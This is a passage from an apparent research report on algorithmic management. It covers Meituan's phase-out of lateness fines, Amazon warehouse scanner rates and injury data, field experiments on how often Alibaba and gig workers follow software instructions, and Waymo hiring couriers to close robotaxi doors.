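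The fines for late deliveries lasted longer, and Meituan phased them out in stages, according to the business reporter 赵 (2026) in *骑手超时罚款退场！18家平台完成算法协商*. It began in 2022 with the riders who work for it through delivery stations. In December 2024 it started a trial in Quanzhou that replaced fines for freelance riders with a points system modelled on the one for driving licences. Riders lose points for late deliveries and earn them for punctual ones. Those who lose too many have to take training or stop accepting orders for a time.

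The system now covers the whole country. On 26 November 2026 the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, the official union body, announced that Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale had completely ended fines for lateness. The change is part of agreements on work rules and algorithms that 18 platforms have signed and that cover more than 25 million workers.

中国宁波网 reports that in some of the trial cities, the late rate rose by only about 0.8% after the fines ended, and complaints fell by 12%. If 0.8% means percentage points, a city where 4% of orders had been late would go to 4.8%, an increase of a fifth. If it means a relative increase, the late rate barely changed. Either way, the great majority of deliveries that had been on time stayed on time, so the fines had apparently been putting riders under a lot of pressure for a small gain in punctuality.

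That conclusion needs some caution because the platforms may have picked cities where they expected the trial to go well, and they were loosening other rules in the same period. Lateness and complaints also don't measure safety. Injury rates before and after the change would show whether riders had stopped taking risks. One rider told the Ningbo site that red lights no longer caused panic. Another, who was usually on time, had noticed little difference and wanted five or ten more minutes per delivery.

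The deadline still affects riders' income under the points system, since a suspended rider earns nothing. A rider who is often late could lose more from a suspension than from the old fines.

Other changes extend the time limit itself. In late July 2026, parts of Suzhou introduced a system that records how long each rider waits at red lights and adds that time to the delivery window, Xinhua reports. The main platforms have promised trials in Beijing. Meituan has also used a simpler version that adds time based on the average wait at each junction, according to *美团推进算法治理优化* (云飞, 2026).

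If the software extends the deadline by the average wait at a red light, a rider who runs the light keeps the extra time. Adding only the time the rider actually waited removes that advantage, but riders paid by the order still lose a little income at every red light. Meituan also rewards riders for obeying traffic rules. In 2025 it spent 70 million yuan on nearly 1.28 million rewards, or about 55 yuan each.

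Delivery time limits now also depend on the weather. A rider in Tianjin told Xinhua that orders with a normal limit of 30 minutes had a limit of about 50 minutes during heavy rain. Meituan has also capped working time. Its app reminds riders to rest after eight hours with orders and logs them off after twelve. Government guidelines published in April 2026 require platforms to hear from unions and worker representatives when they change the rules for allocating orders, setting pay or estimating delivery times.

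Most of this information comes from the platforms, the official union and state media, which all have reasons to present the reforms as a success. The fines have probably ended, because riders can easily check that claim. Outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether the time limits for ordinary orders in good weather have become longer.

### How customers and couriers read the same map

Customers can watch the delivery on a map and complain, which also puts pressure on riders to meet deadlines. Meng and colleagues interviewed 23 customers and 17 couriers in China about what they see on the map. The two groups often drew opposite conclusions from the same data.

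| On the customer's screen | How customers read it | What couriers described |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A dot that has stopped moving | The courier is idle or busy with another order | A slow kitchen, a locked building or a lost signal |
| An arrival time in minutes | A promise by the courier | A platform's prediction that customers take as fact |
| A route with a bend in it | A detour for the courier's own benefit | Congestion or a blocked road |
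| An order stuck at the restaurant | The courier is slacking | A delay in the kitchen or in dispatch |

One customer who planned rest breaks around the estimated arrival time described lateness as a "breach of contract", but software had produced the estimate and the courier had never agreed to it. Kumar and Narayanan (2026), in *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, interviewed 16 gig workers in India and found that they tended to believe human teams were making decisions that software made.

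The platform has more information than either the customer or the courier, because it needs the couriers' positions and the combined routes to dispatch orders. Yet customers see little of the reasoning behind a delay. Meng and colleagues did not interview anyone at the platforms, and they say they cannot tell whether the platforms show so little for commercial reasons or to keep the screen simple.

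Couriers adapt to being watched. One follows the app's route instead of a faster shortcut because the shortcut passes through an area with no signal, where the courier would disappear from the customer's map. Another moves a little when an order has been stationary for too long. A third sometimes delivers a more distant order first because its status is more likely to alarm the customer. Meng and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target.

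These habits complicate the claim that dispatch software learns to require faster deliveries. Couriers who run red lights make the trip records look faster than safe riding allows, while those who avoid shortcuts make them look slower than necessary. A program trained on these records would learn from both distortions. The interviews don't show which effect is larger, and with only 17 couriers, all recruited through social media, they can't establish how common either habit is.

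Meng and colleagues suggest that platforms show a range of arrival times, such as 15 to 22 minutes, and explain why a rider's dot has stopped, such as a wait for a lift. They have not tested these ideas, though according to Xinhua, Chinese platforms have begun to show customers a time window instead of a single minute. The app may give riders back the time they spend at a red light, but customers still see a dot that isn't moving and aren't shown the adjustment.

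## Amazon warehouses: instructions for each item, timed by scanner

Uber drivers and delivery couriers can decline an offer, so the software has to allow for refusals when it matches them with jobs. An Amazon warehouse worker is an employee on a shift, and the screen that shows the next item has no button for declining it. The software measures how quickly the worker finishes each item and doesn't need to predict whether the worker will accept it.

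Amazon has more than 1,000 warehouses in the United States, with over 740,000 workers, according to the Senate HELP Committee's *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024). Staff for the committee's chairman at the time, Senator Bernie Sanders, wrote it after interviewing 135 workers and reading some of Amazon's internal documents. The report is very critical of Amazon, which disputes most of its conclusions, but it is one of the most detailed public accounts of how the work is done.

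### One order through a fulfilment centre

An Amazon fulfilment centre is a warehouse that holds goods until customers order them. Workers called stowers put the goods away. In centres with robots, a low robot carries a tall storage unit, called a pod, to the stower's workstation. The stower scans an item, puts it in the pod and scans the place where it went. The two scans record the item's location in the software. The software also influences where stowers put items. Amazon says its algorithms direct workers to stow and pick between mid-thigh and shoulder height, and that this reduced the cumulative force on the lower back by an average of 5%.

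When the order arrives, the software assigns the book to a picker. A robot brings the pod to the picker's station or, in centres without robots, a handheld scanner sends the picker along a route through the aisles. In *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025), a study of Amazon warehouse workers, one picker describes scanning a container called a tote, then the item's location, then the item. Each scan confirms a step, and the software moves to the next. If the picker scans the wrong item, Amazon records an error.

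The tote then goes to a packer, whose screen shows the order. A former packer near St. Louis told the Senate staff about having 37 seconds to tape a box together, fetch the order, scan every item, add bubble wrap, close and label the box, and put it on the conveyor. The limit was the same whether the order had one item or twenty. Amazon expected 80 boxes an hour, which would take about 49 minutes at 37 seconds each and leave 11 minutes for everything else.

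Totes, shelves, workstations and workers' badges have barcodes. Workers scan their badges to log in, so the software can link each movement of an item to a person and a time. A picker gets a new instruction about every ten seconds, while an Uber driver gets one for a trip that may last twenty minutes.

Workers who restock packing stations or collect empty totes scan very little, so the software counts them as idle unless they or a manager enters the task by hand.

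### Twelve seconds an item

The rate is the number of items Amazon expects a worker to handle per hour. The table shows the upper end of the rates that workers in robotic centres reported to the Senate HELP Committee, and the time each rate leaves per item.

| Job | Expected rate per hour | Seconds for each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stowing items | Up to 350 | 10.3 |
| Picking items | Up to 450 | 8 |
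| Packing orders of several items | Up to 200 | 18 |
| Sealing small packages by machine | Up to 600 | 6 |

At a rate of 300 items an hour, a worker has 12 seconds per item. If the worker spends ten minutes walking to the toilet and back, which is realistic in a building of a million square feet, they have to handle each item in 10 seconds to finish the hour with 300. Averaged over five hours, the same break only reduces the time per item to 11.6 seconds. The pressure the rate creates therefore depends on how often managers check it, and some workers can see their rate on a screen all day.

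Many workstations also show the takt time, Amazon's term for the time between scans. The timer restarts with every item. One worker had to average 13 seconds or less over the whole shift, including time lost to stretching, toilet breaks and machine faults.

Amazon also measures idle time from the last scan, but working faster afterwards doesn't erase the gap. The worker who catches up to 300 items still has a ten-minute gap on record. Amazon calls such gaps "time off task", and until a few years ago it counted any unplanned gap of five minutes or more. Under the definitions it gave the Senate staff in 2024, unexplained idle time matters once it adds up to 30 minutes in a shift, and it becomes time off task after an hour. Several long toilet breaks in a shift might therefore still be a problem, though a single one no longer would be.

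In December 2023 the software at a warehouse in Washington state recorded 48 idle minutes for a worker, who explained that they had needed the toilet several times. A manager subtracted 14 minutes for the walk there and back and issued a written warning for the remaining 34. The software measured the idle time, but the manager decided to excuse the walk and not the time spent in the toilet.

Amazon has repeatedly denied that it has fixed quotas. It says it bases its expectations on what the team at each site is achieving, and asks only for what the vast majority of workers have shown they can do. Each week it compares workers with others doing the same job in the same building, and the slowest 5% may receive a warning.

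This ranking could produce the kind of loop that may have shortened delivery times in China. Among 200 pickers, ten are always in the slowest 5%, however fast they all work. If those ten speed up to escape a warning, another ten take their place and the average rises. Amazon could then reasonably conclude that the faster pace was achievable. In 2020 it had a safeguard, which put the slowest workers in line for a warning only if they were also at or below half the expected rate. The Senate staff could not establish whether that rule still applies. If it does, most workers have little to fear from the ranking, though many of those interviewed still feared it.

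### Three hundred dismissals in Baltimore

The best-known evidence that Amazon's software could end someone's job is a letter that a lawyer for Amazon sent to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that handles complaints about labour rights. Citing the letter, CBS News reported that between August 2017 and September 2018, Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers at a Baltimore warehouse for inefficiency, roughly a tenth of the workforce there. According to the letter, the system generated warnings and dismissals "without input from supervisors".

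Amazon said the lawyer was wrong. In KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*, the company called it "absolutely not true" that an automatic system dismissed employees, and said it was correcting the record with the agency. But it confirmed to Business Insider that about 300 employees in Baltimore had "turned over" for productivity reasons.

The letter also described managers checking workers' explanations for absences and stopping warnings they thought were unfair. Managers therefore had some control over warnings, and the disagreement is about whether anyone had to approve the dismissals that followed. If a dismissal notice goes out unless someone stops it, a manager who is too busy to review it has in effect dismissed the worker, whereas a required signature would keep the worker employed until someone looked at the case.

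Amazon also sometimes issued warnings for small lapses in those years. Claims Journal describes a worker in New York City who received one for four errors in a week of more than 15,800 correct picks, an error rate of about 0.03%. A worker in New Jersey received one for returning from a break four minutes late. Amazon said these warnings did not reflect its current policies.

Amazon has changed the system several times since. It paused warnings for slow work in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, and brought them back that October for the slowest 3% of workers. It later raised the share to 5%. In June 2021 it said it had begun averaging time off task over a longer period before speaking to workers about it. It told the Senate staff that it dismisses very few people under the current system. Several US states now require warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas.

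### How workers get around the scanner

EunJeong Cheon spent about two years studying how workers deal with these measurements. From September 2020 she followed three online communities run by Amazon warehouse workers, at times for more than 20 hours a week. She also interviewed 16 members, who worked as pickers, packers and stowers at 16 warehouses in 12 states. She did not go inside the warehouses or interview managers. Cheon and Erickson argue that access arranged through Amazon would have restricted what they could report.

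Workers told Cheon about what they called "tricks". A stower with ten copies of a book is supposed to scan the book, shelve it and scan the shelf for each copy. One stower instead does all the scanning first and then shelves the ten books in a single pile, so the software records ten very fast stows. A picker with a printer on their cart prints the barcodes for items and locations and scans them all from one spot, without walking to each shelf.

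Some pickers choose their work, although the software is supposed to distribute it evenly. When they get a route with long walks, they log out for five minutes, until the system gives it to someone else, and then log back in for a better one. This is the closest thing in the warehouse to declining an offer, and as at Uber, the task still gets done by another person.

Workers also found ways to avoid being recorded as idle. Pickers found that time spent on a certain menu screen didn't count as idle, so they opened it before going to the toilet. One stower would ask a friend at a nearby station to come over after two or three minutes and scan an item for the stower.

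These tricks work because a scan proves only that someone scanned a barcode, and the software infers the rest. The inference about the ten books is correct if the stower counted properly. When a friend scans the item, the software records a worker at a station that is empty. The Chinese couriers who move a little to keep customers calm exploit the same weakness.

Cheon and Erickson interpret most of the tricks as a form of consent. They draw on the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who took a factory job and became absorbed in the game of beating his quota, even though he knew it made him work harder for the company. A picker who cheats to raise their rate has likewise accepted that the rate is what matters. Lindsey Cameron says something similar about Uber drivers, but Cheon and Erickson's version is easier to test because they also describe behaviour that isn't consent, such as clocking in with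 a fake location or hiding in the toilets.

Their study can't show how common the tricks are, because people who discuss scanners online probably know more tricks than their colleagues. Experiments in Alibaba's warehouses give a better idea of how often workers depart from the software's instructions.

Amazon also provides optional games at many workstations, in which workers advance by completing tasks faster. Amazon says the games are meant to make the work more engaging, not to speed people up. But according to an internal system that a manager showed the Senate staff, workers who play them become 20% more productive over time.

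### Managers who correct the software, and software that directs managers

Warehouse workers have a manager on the floor, whereas an Uber driver who thinks the app has made a mistake often has nobody nearby to ask. The workers Cheon interviewed thought the manager mattered as much as the software. If a conveyor breaks down, the scans stop and the system records idle time, but the worker can explain what happened and the manager can clear the record.

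Managers don't always believe the explanation. The system wrongly recorded one worker as taking an hour's break. The worker got the record corrected, and attributed this to being on good terms with management. Another said managers sometimes edited the records to hide hours and make their own productivity figures look better. Cheon and Erickson conclude that workers saw managers as the unpredictable part of the system. They base this entirely on workers' accounts, and managers might describe the same decisions as common sense.

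Managers can question the software more easily than a driver with a few seconds to answer an offer. They can see that the conveyor has stopped. But software also directs some managers. The Senate HELP Committee found that at several warehouses, a program called Apollo gives junior managers a daily list of checks to carry out on workers. In one check, the manager asks a stower to state the expected rate (250 items an hour) and takt time (12 seconds). In another, the manager checks whether the worker takes less than a second to read the screen.

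Two junior managers said they had to do these checks on the slowest workers every shift and answer to their own managers if they didn't. One was uncomfortable being told to push workers who might just be having a bad day. Such managers can still override the software in individual cases, but have little reason to do it often.

### Does the pace injure people?

In 2023 Amazon recorded 6.54 injuries per 100 full-time workers at its warehouses, over 30% more than the industry average and nearly double the rate at other companies' warehouses. The figures come from companies' reports to the US workplace safety regulator and cover injuries that needed more than first aid.

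Amazon prefers to compare itself with warehouses that have at least 1,000 workers, where the average injury rate was 5.4. It says this is the fair category because its buildings in the comparison have 1,400 workers on average. But Amazon employs nearly 80% of the people in that category, so its rate there could be at most about 25% above the average, even if nobody at the other companies got hurt.

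Amazon also argues that if speed caused injuries, they would have risen as its deliveries got faster, but its injury rate fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023. However, Amazon attributes the faster deliveries to keeping goods closer to customers, not to pushing workers harder. If that's right, we can learn very little from the trend about what happens when people work faster. The yearly figures for its warehouses also look less like steady improvement.

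| Year | Amazon's recorded injuries per 100 workers |
| --- | --- |
| 2019 | 9.01 |
| 2020 | 6.59 |
| 2021 | 7.64 |
| 2022 | 6.97 |
| 2023 | 6.54 |

Almost all the improvement in the injury rate came in 2020, when Amazon paused warnings for slow work for about seven months. The rate rose again the year after the warnings returned. That fits the idea that pressure to work fast causes injuries, but the pandemic changed many other things in 2020, including how much time off workers could take.

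An internal Amazon team tried to separate these causes in a study called Project Soteria. It concluded that pausing the warnings had helped reduce injuries, and that each additional 15 hours of flexible time off lowered the likelihood of a reported injury by 15%. In some warehouses, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning for slow work. The team asked to keep the pause and provide more time off. Senior managers refused and asked for ideas that would reduce injuries without "negatively impacting rate/productivity".

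A second team, Core AI, later reviewed Soteria's data and reached the opposite conclusion. People who handled 250 items an hour had nearly half the injury rate of those who handled 100. Core AI suggested that some workers were both slower and more prone to injury, a trait it called "frailty".

In both studies, cause is hard to tell from effect. A picker who hurts a shoulder in the morning slows down and reports the injury in the afternoon, so Core AI's data would show a slow worker getting injured. The team acknowledged this problem and its lack of data on the rates workers were supposed to meet. The same problem affects Soteria's finding about warnings. A worker whose back already hurts may slow down, get a warning for working slowly and report the injury the following week.

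In 2022 Soteria proposed a pilot that would add a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before each new pod arrived at a station. Comparing injuries at stations with and without the gap would have been much better evidence than either team's analysis, but Core AI advised against the pilot and Amazon dropped it.

Between April and June 2021, Amazon tried moving pickers at one warehouse in Washington state to a different job for at least a quarter of their shift. Injuries to muscles and joints fell by half. Picking slowed from 300 items an hour to 260 at first, but by the end it was faster than before the trial. These results are encouraging, though they come from one site over three months. Amazon has since said that it rotates jobs in some form.

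Another internal study, Project Elderwand, calculated that a picker should make no more than 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift to limit the risk of back injury. A picker working at 300 an hour reaches that limit after about six and a half hours. The team proposed using software to enforce the limit by requiring breaks. This would have been easy to build because the system already counts every pick, but Amazon decided against it. Amazon says a pilot showed that forced breaks were ineffective.

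Amazon's strongest evidence is a court case in which Washington state's safety regulator accused it of endangering workers. After six weeks of testimony, a judge who had heard about Soteria and its flaws ruled that the regulator had not shown the pace of work to be hazardous. Amazon says the decision was upheld on appeal. The ruling does not establish that the pace is safe. Overall, the evidence makes it likely that pressure to work fast causes some of the injuries, but nobody has measured how many.

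More recent figures don't resolve this. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure To Deliver* (2025), from a coalition of unions, puts Amazon's serious injury rate in 2024 at twice that of the warehouse industry. Amazon's *2025 Year in Review* reports a 43% improvement in its worldwide injury rate over six years. That comparison also starts from 2019, an unusually bad year in the American warehouses.

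### Robots on the floor and AI advice for managers

Hill (2025) reports that Amazon has deployed one million robots, roughly one for each of its frontline employees. Most of the robots Hill describes move shelves, while people still handle the items. In October 2025 Amazon announced Blue Jay, a robot that does some of the handling as well. It has several arms hanging from the ceiling and combines three formerly separate robotic stations, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025). In early tests in South Carolina it could pick, stow and group most types of item, AWSInsider (2025) reported. Amazon said this would let employees move from stowing to quality control and problem-solving.

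Robots can also make the remaining human jobs more repetitive. A picker who walks between shelves rests briefly from lifting on each trip. When robots bring pods one after another, the picker stands in one place and the robots set the pace, which is why Soteria recommended a gap between pods.

At the same time, Amazon announced Project Eluna, an AI system for managers that uses past and live data from a building to predict bottlenecks. Managers can ask it, for example, where to move people to avoid one. Amazon describes it as "agentic" and says it can act with a degree of autonomy, but it recommends actions to managers. If a manager has to approve each move, it isn't an autonomous agent in the sense defined earlier. The first pilot was at a fulfilment centre in Tennessee during the 2025 holiday season and focused on sorting packages.

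If Eluna recommends moving ten people from packing to sorting and the manager agrees, they walk across the building. They may think the move was entirely the manager's idea. The manager can refuse, but managers already have to explain missed targets to their superiors. A bottleneck would be hard to explain after refusing the advice, so many managers will probably accept most of Eluna's recommendations.

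Amazon also wants Eluna to help plan job rotations that protect workers' bodies, according to Automated Warehouse's *Amazon testing Blue Jay robot to simplify warehouse operations*. The 2021 trial suggests that such rotations could prevent many injuries. They also slowed picking at first, so a system built only to keep packages moving might never recommend them.

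## Field experiments on how often workers follow software

Trip counts and interviews show that people do physical work for dispatch software, but not how often they follow its instructions exactly. Studies that compare each instruction with what the worker did provide better evidence. The best are field experiments, in which researchers change the instructions for randomly chosen workers in a real workforce and leave everyone else's unchanged.

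How often workers follow software varies widely between studies. Packers in Alibaba's warehouses followed it for about 94% of packages, while delivery drivers in one study departed from the planned order in 75% of deliveries. Much of the gap comes from how burdensome the instructions are to follow and what researchers count as a departure.

### Packing boxes at Alibaba

Alibaba's software tells packers which box to use for each order, which items to put in it and in what sequence, to try to minimize wasted space. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, typically by taking a larger box.

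They distinguish two causes of departures from the software's instructions. In an information deviation, the packer knows something the software doesn't and has a better solution. The software might have the right measurements for a lamp but no record that its shade will crack under a heavy book. In a complexity deviation, the instructions would work, but the packer can't carry them out precisely or would rather not. Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, gives the example of orders with many items or unusual shapes. A packer may try to fit nine objects into a tight box, give up and fetch a bigger one, which would help to explain why departures slowed the work down. Forcing every packer to comply would save some cardboard on complex orders but damage some items when the software lacks information.

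Sun and colleagues changed the instructions instead. They trained a model to predict which packages would make packers switch to a larger box, and a new program then prescribed a larger box for those packages from the start. In a two-week trial in August and September 2018, with 757 workers and 782,360 packages, they randomly assigned each order to the old program or the new one. On the targeted packages, switching fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. These are the journal's figures, which are safer to use than the 30.1% and 24.5% in an abstract on the website of co-author Van Mieghem's university, though the drop is nearly the same in both. According to Miller, the new program could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year, because the time it saves is worth more than the extra cardboard.

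Compliance rose because the new instructions were closer to what packers would have done anyway. DiDi's software does something similar when it forecasts which drivers will refuse. Departure rates also varied widely around the 5.8% average. Packers departed from the old instructions about five times as often on the targeted packages as they did overall.

A packer who takes a larger box than the software recommended has still packed the order. If compliance means that the goods left the warehouse, the rate was probably much closer to 100% than to 94%.

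### Advice that costs the worker something

*When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* (Kawaguchi, 2019) tested what happens when following software means more work. A program advised workers at a Japanese drinks company on which products to stock in each vending machine, and updated its advice every week based on sales. The program raised revenue in simulations but not in the field, because on average the workers did not follow it, according to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023).

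These workers had incentives to increase sales, so they had a reason to take good advice. According to an earlier summary, HKUST (2022), they said they ignored it mainly because it meant extra work, and the best performers were more likely than the others to ignore it. When Kawaguchi asked workers to forecast the sales of new products and fed their answers into the program, some began to follow it, and the best performers were then more likely than the others to do so. Even then, workers avoided using it on the busiest machines. They may have been right to be wary, since Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul note in their review of earlier research that workers who ignored the advice did no worse.

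Ride-hailing drivers can lose income by following advice. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied a large Asian platform that had begun to recommend where idle drivers should go next. The platform made these recommendations to improve the efficiency of the whole system, which doesn't necessarily raise the income of the driver who receives one. If forty drivers are waiting at a station, all of them may benefit when ten leave for a suburb, but the thirty who stay probably benefit most.

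Drivers often resisted these recommendations, though the abstract doesn't give the share who followed them. They were less likely to follow a recommendation that contradicted their own experience of that place at that time of day, or if other drivers were doing something else. Liu and colleagues call the second pattern herding, but it is hard to be sure that drivers were copying each other, because a blocked road would also keep all of them away. The finding about drivers' own experience is easier to trust because it doesn't have this problem.

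*i-Rebalance* (2024) showed drivers a map, a recommended area and the income they could expect there, and asked whether they would go. Drivers accepted more often when the expected income was higher and when the area suited their own preferences. Because they were responding to scenarios, their answers may overstate how often they would actually go. According to *Vehicle Rebalancing Under Adherence Uncertainty* (2024), models of how to spread a fleet across a city typically assume that every driver complies, which the paper calls unrealistic.

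Parcel couriers have even more freedom, because they usually decide the order of their stops. *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery* (Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul, 2025) cites Li and Phillips for the 75% figure and examines 1.4 million deliveries made in Shanghai over six months. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul don't know which navigation tools the couriers had, so they calculated the fastest route and compared it with the one each courier took. Couriers tended to go to the nearest stop next, even when that made the whole route slower, and did so more in rush hour and with many parcels left. At the median, the predicted travel time was 54% longer than on the fastest route, or just over an hour and a half instead of an hour.

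Some of that apparent waste may be good judgement. A courier who detours to reach an office before it closes looks inefficient if only travel time is counted. Either way, the parcels in the data arrived. These couriers look far less compliant than Alibaba's packers when judged on following the prescribed sequence, but the two groups may be fairly similar in whether they finished the job.

Studies have found different effects of experience on how often workers follow software. In *Learning on the Go*, Jiang and Sinchaisri (2025) analysed 1.2 million orders that 5,292 gig workers completed for a retail delivery platform in New York. Workers see a list of all the orders in their area, with some marked as recommended. Newcomers relied heavily on the recommendations, and experienced workers increasingly chose for themselves. Liu and colleagues found that experience and good results from following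 the software's advice both made drivers less prone to herding and more willing to take the advice. Perhaps experience mostly teaches workers how good the advice is, and the drivers were getting better advice than the delivery workers.

### Does it matter that the instruction comes from software?

In all of these cases the workers could weigh the instruction itself, but they may also care who, or what, issued it. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) reports a 15-day test of this at another Alibaba warehouse, where pickers work through lists of about 20 items. Half of the pickers scanned a barcode and received each list from a machine, and the other half received theirs from a person. An algorithm assigned the lists in both groups by the same rule, and the researchers made sure that neither group had harder ones.

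Pickers care who assigns their lists because, as McGill Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms* explains, some lists have heavier items or longer walks, and a person handing them out might have favourites. Pickers who believed that an algorithm had chosen their lists rated the process as fairer by 0.94 to 1.02 standard deviations than those who believed a person had. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average picker in the algorithm group would have rated it higher than more than four-fifths of the other group did. The algorithm group also picked 17.9% faster, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap*, or 15.6% faster after the researchers adjusted for workers' demographics, the time of day and the workload.

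That is a very large effect for a change in who hands over a list. The trial had only 50 workers, about 25 in each group, so a few unusually fast pickers could shift the result. However, the effect lasted beyond the first day, and a second experiment with different workers produced much the same result. The trial can't show whether the machine sped people up or the person slowed them down, because both arrangements were new to the pickers, who had previously taken a printed list from a pile on a table.

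Bai and colleagues measured how fast pickers worked, not how often they followed instructions, and pickers in both groups worked through the lists they received. The group with the human distributor was also following an algorithm without knowing it. Amazon workers whose manager passes on recommendations from Eluna could be doing the same.

Xu and colleagues ran an experiment with more than 11,000 truck drivers who received calls from a logistics dispatcher's voice chatbot. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* reports that drivers engaged less when the chatbot disclosed what it was. Giving it filler words and interjections, so that it sounded more human, reduced the effect, so a company that wants drivers to cooperate has a reason to make its software sound like a person.

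*Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) describes the experiments as contradictory and suggests that people work harder for software when they value its impartiality, particularly if they expect a human manager to be biased. This explanation fits both trials reasonably well. The pickers worried specifically about favouritism, but it isn't obvious that the truck drivers worried about it from a human dispatcher.

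A manager's discretion can also be useful. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, ran an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where analysts received lists of cases from either managers or an algorithm. The algorithm's lists reduced the share of cases that analysts finished on time by 5 percentage points. This was office work, so it is weak evidence about lifting and driving. In the Alibaba trial, Bai and colleagues kept the assignments the same and changed only their apparent source, whereas in Peru the assignments themselves differed, and the managers' were apparently better. Ferreira and Cermeño León also gave some cases, chosen at random, a suggested completion date, which raised timely completion by about 4 percentage points, nearly as much as the algorithm's lists reduced it.

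### Ten instructions in a row

Any plan more ambitious than packing a single box would take a series of instructions, probably to several people. If each step goes as prescribed 94.2% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all ten steps of a ten-step plan do is 0.942^10, or about 55%. Taken at face value, this means that software directing people through such a plan would fail nearly half the time.

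The result depends heavily on the assumptions, though. Each row of the table keeps the average departure rate at 5.8% per step.

| Assumption | Chance that the job succeeds |
| --- | --- |
| Departures are independent, and any departure ruins the job | 55% |
| Any departure ruins the job, but no job has more than one | 42% |
| Any departure ruins the job, but all of them fall in a fifth of jobs | 81% |
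| Departures are independent, and only one in ten ruins the job | 94% |
| Departures are independent, and a second person can retry each failed step | 97% |

The third row is closer to what happened at Alibaba than the first, because departures there clustered in awkward packages. Suppose a fifth of jobs are hard, and workers depart from 29% of the instructions in those jobs and from none in the rest. The average is still 5.8%, but all of the easier jobs succeed, and so do a few of the hard ones. The second row is the worst case, and would require departures to be spread out across jobs, perhaps because a worker who has made a mistake is careful for the rest of the job.

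The last two rows matter more. In most cases where workers in these studies departed from the software's instructions, they still completed the task, as when they used a larger box or rearranged the route. Dispatch software can also usually send a failed task to someone else, as Uber's does when a driver declines. For both reasons, 55% is far too low on this view.

It can also be too high. The 94.2% comes from a routine task at a packing station. If only a quarter of people will follow one of the ten instructions, the plan succeeds at most a quarter of the time on the first attempt, even if everyone follows the other nine.

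Retrying also works only if the software receives information that a step has failed. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul review research by Arora and colleagues on delivery drivers who marked parcels as failed deliveries without trying to deliver them. Drivers did this more at addresses where earlier attempts had failed, and where the customer seemed unlikely to complain. The software at least has a record that such a parcel still needs delivering, although the recorded reason for the failure is wrong. The Amazon stower whose friend scans an item is a harder case. A plan that depended on the stower being there would fail, and nothing in the software's records would prompt it to send anyone else.

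### Routine tasks from a known employer

None of these studies supports the claim that 94% of people will do whatever software tells them. The packers worked in Alibaba's warehouses, and the drivers knew which platform they were driving for. Bai and colleagues misled pickers about the source of their lists, but the pickers still knew whose warehouse they were in. The instructions were lawful and ordinary, and the workers had little reason to ask what a box or a bottle of tea was for.

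Workers' reasons for departing from instructions were ordinary too. They wanted to save effort or earn more, or they thought they knew better. These reasons don't show whether they would have followed a harmful instruction that was easy and well paid. People might refuse for moral reasons that never came up when they were choosing between boxes, or because a stranger's request made them suspicious. The packers' departures from 5.8% of their instructions also aren't evidence that they would resist harmful ones.

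In the closest experiments on moral questions, Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024, *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors*) found that people followed advice to behave ethically less often when it came from an AI supervisor than from a human one. They attribute this to people worrying less about what an AI thinks of them. Someone who doesn't mind an AI's disapproval might find it easier to refuse an improper order from one, but might also behave worse when only software is monitoring them. The experiments don't show which effect would matter more.

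Researchers could test whether couriers accept a harmless but odd errand from an unknown sender as often as an ordinary delivery at the same pay, and count how many ask what the errand is for. The errand would have to be harmless because sending real workers on harmful ones would be unethical.

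## Orders from outside the platform: robotaxi doors and a fatal scam errand

Platforms also send their workers on jobs for outsiders, and the workers may learn little about who they are. In early 2026, DoorDash couriers in Atlanta were closing car doors for a robotaxi company. Two years earlier, phone scammers used Uber to send a driver to the home of a man they were threatening, and the man killed the driver.

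### A taxi that can't close its own door

Alphabet's Waymo runs driverless taxis that won't move unless every door is fully closed. Dnistran (2025) explains in *Waymo Ditched Drivers, But It’s Paying People To Close Robotaxi Doors* that most of them have been electric Jaguars with ordinary doors, which a person has to close. If a passenger leaves a door ajar, the car is stuck, sometimes in traffic.

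A screenshot on Reddit showed that DoorDash had offered a courier in Atlanta $6.25 to go to a Waymo car downtown and close its door, plus $5 on completion, according to Gioino (2026), in *Some Waymo riders are so lazy that gig workers are getting paid*. The Independent's *Waymo is paying DoorDash drivers to close robotaxi doors left open* adds that the $5 depended on proof of completion. Splitting the payment makes sense because any passer-by can close the door before the courier arrives. The two companies confirmed the pilot and, in a joint statement quoted in 404 Media's *Waymo Is Getting DoorDashers to Close Doors on Self Driving Cars*, called open doors a "rare event".

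In Los Angeles, Waymo gets the same help through Honk, an app that works like Uber for towing companies. Evangelica Cuevas, who owns one of those companies, told Bonos in *When robot taxis get stuck* that Honk pays about $22 to $24 for closing a door and $60 to $80 for a tow. Cuevas and her workers don't always get the car's exact location and can spend ten minutes to an hour looking for it, and $24 is poor pay for an hour with a tow truck. Waymo says it has a backup source of location data.

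Tow operators can refuse too. When a power cut in San Francisco stranded Waymo cars in December 2025, the manager of one towing company turned down Waymo's requests. The pay was below the $250 he normally charged, and he worried about having to pay for any damage to the cars' sensors. The power cut also caused a backlog of requests from the cars to Waymo's remote staff.

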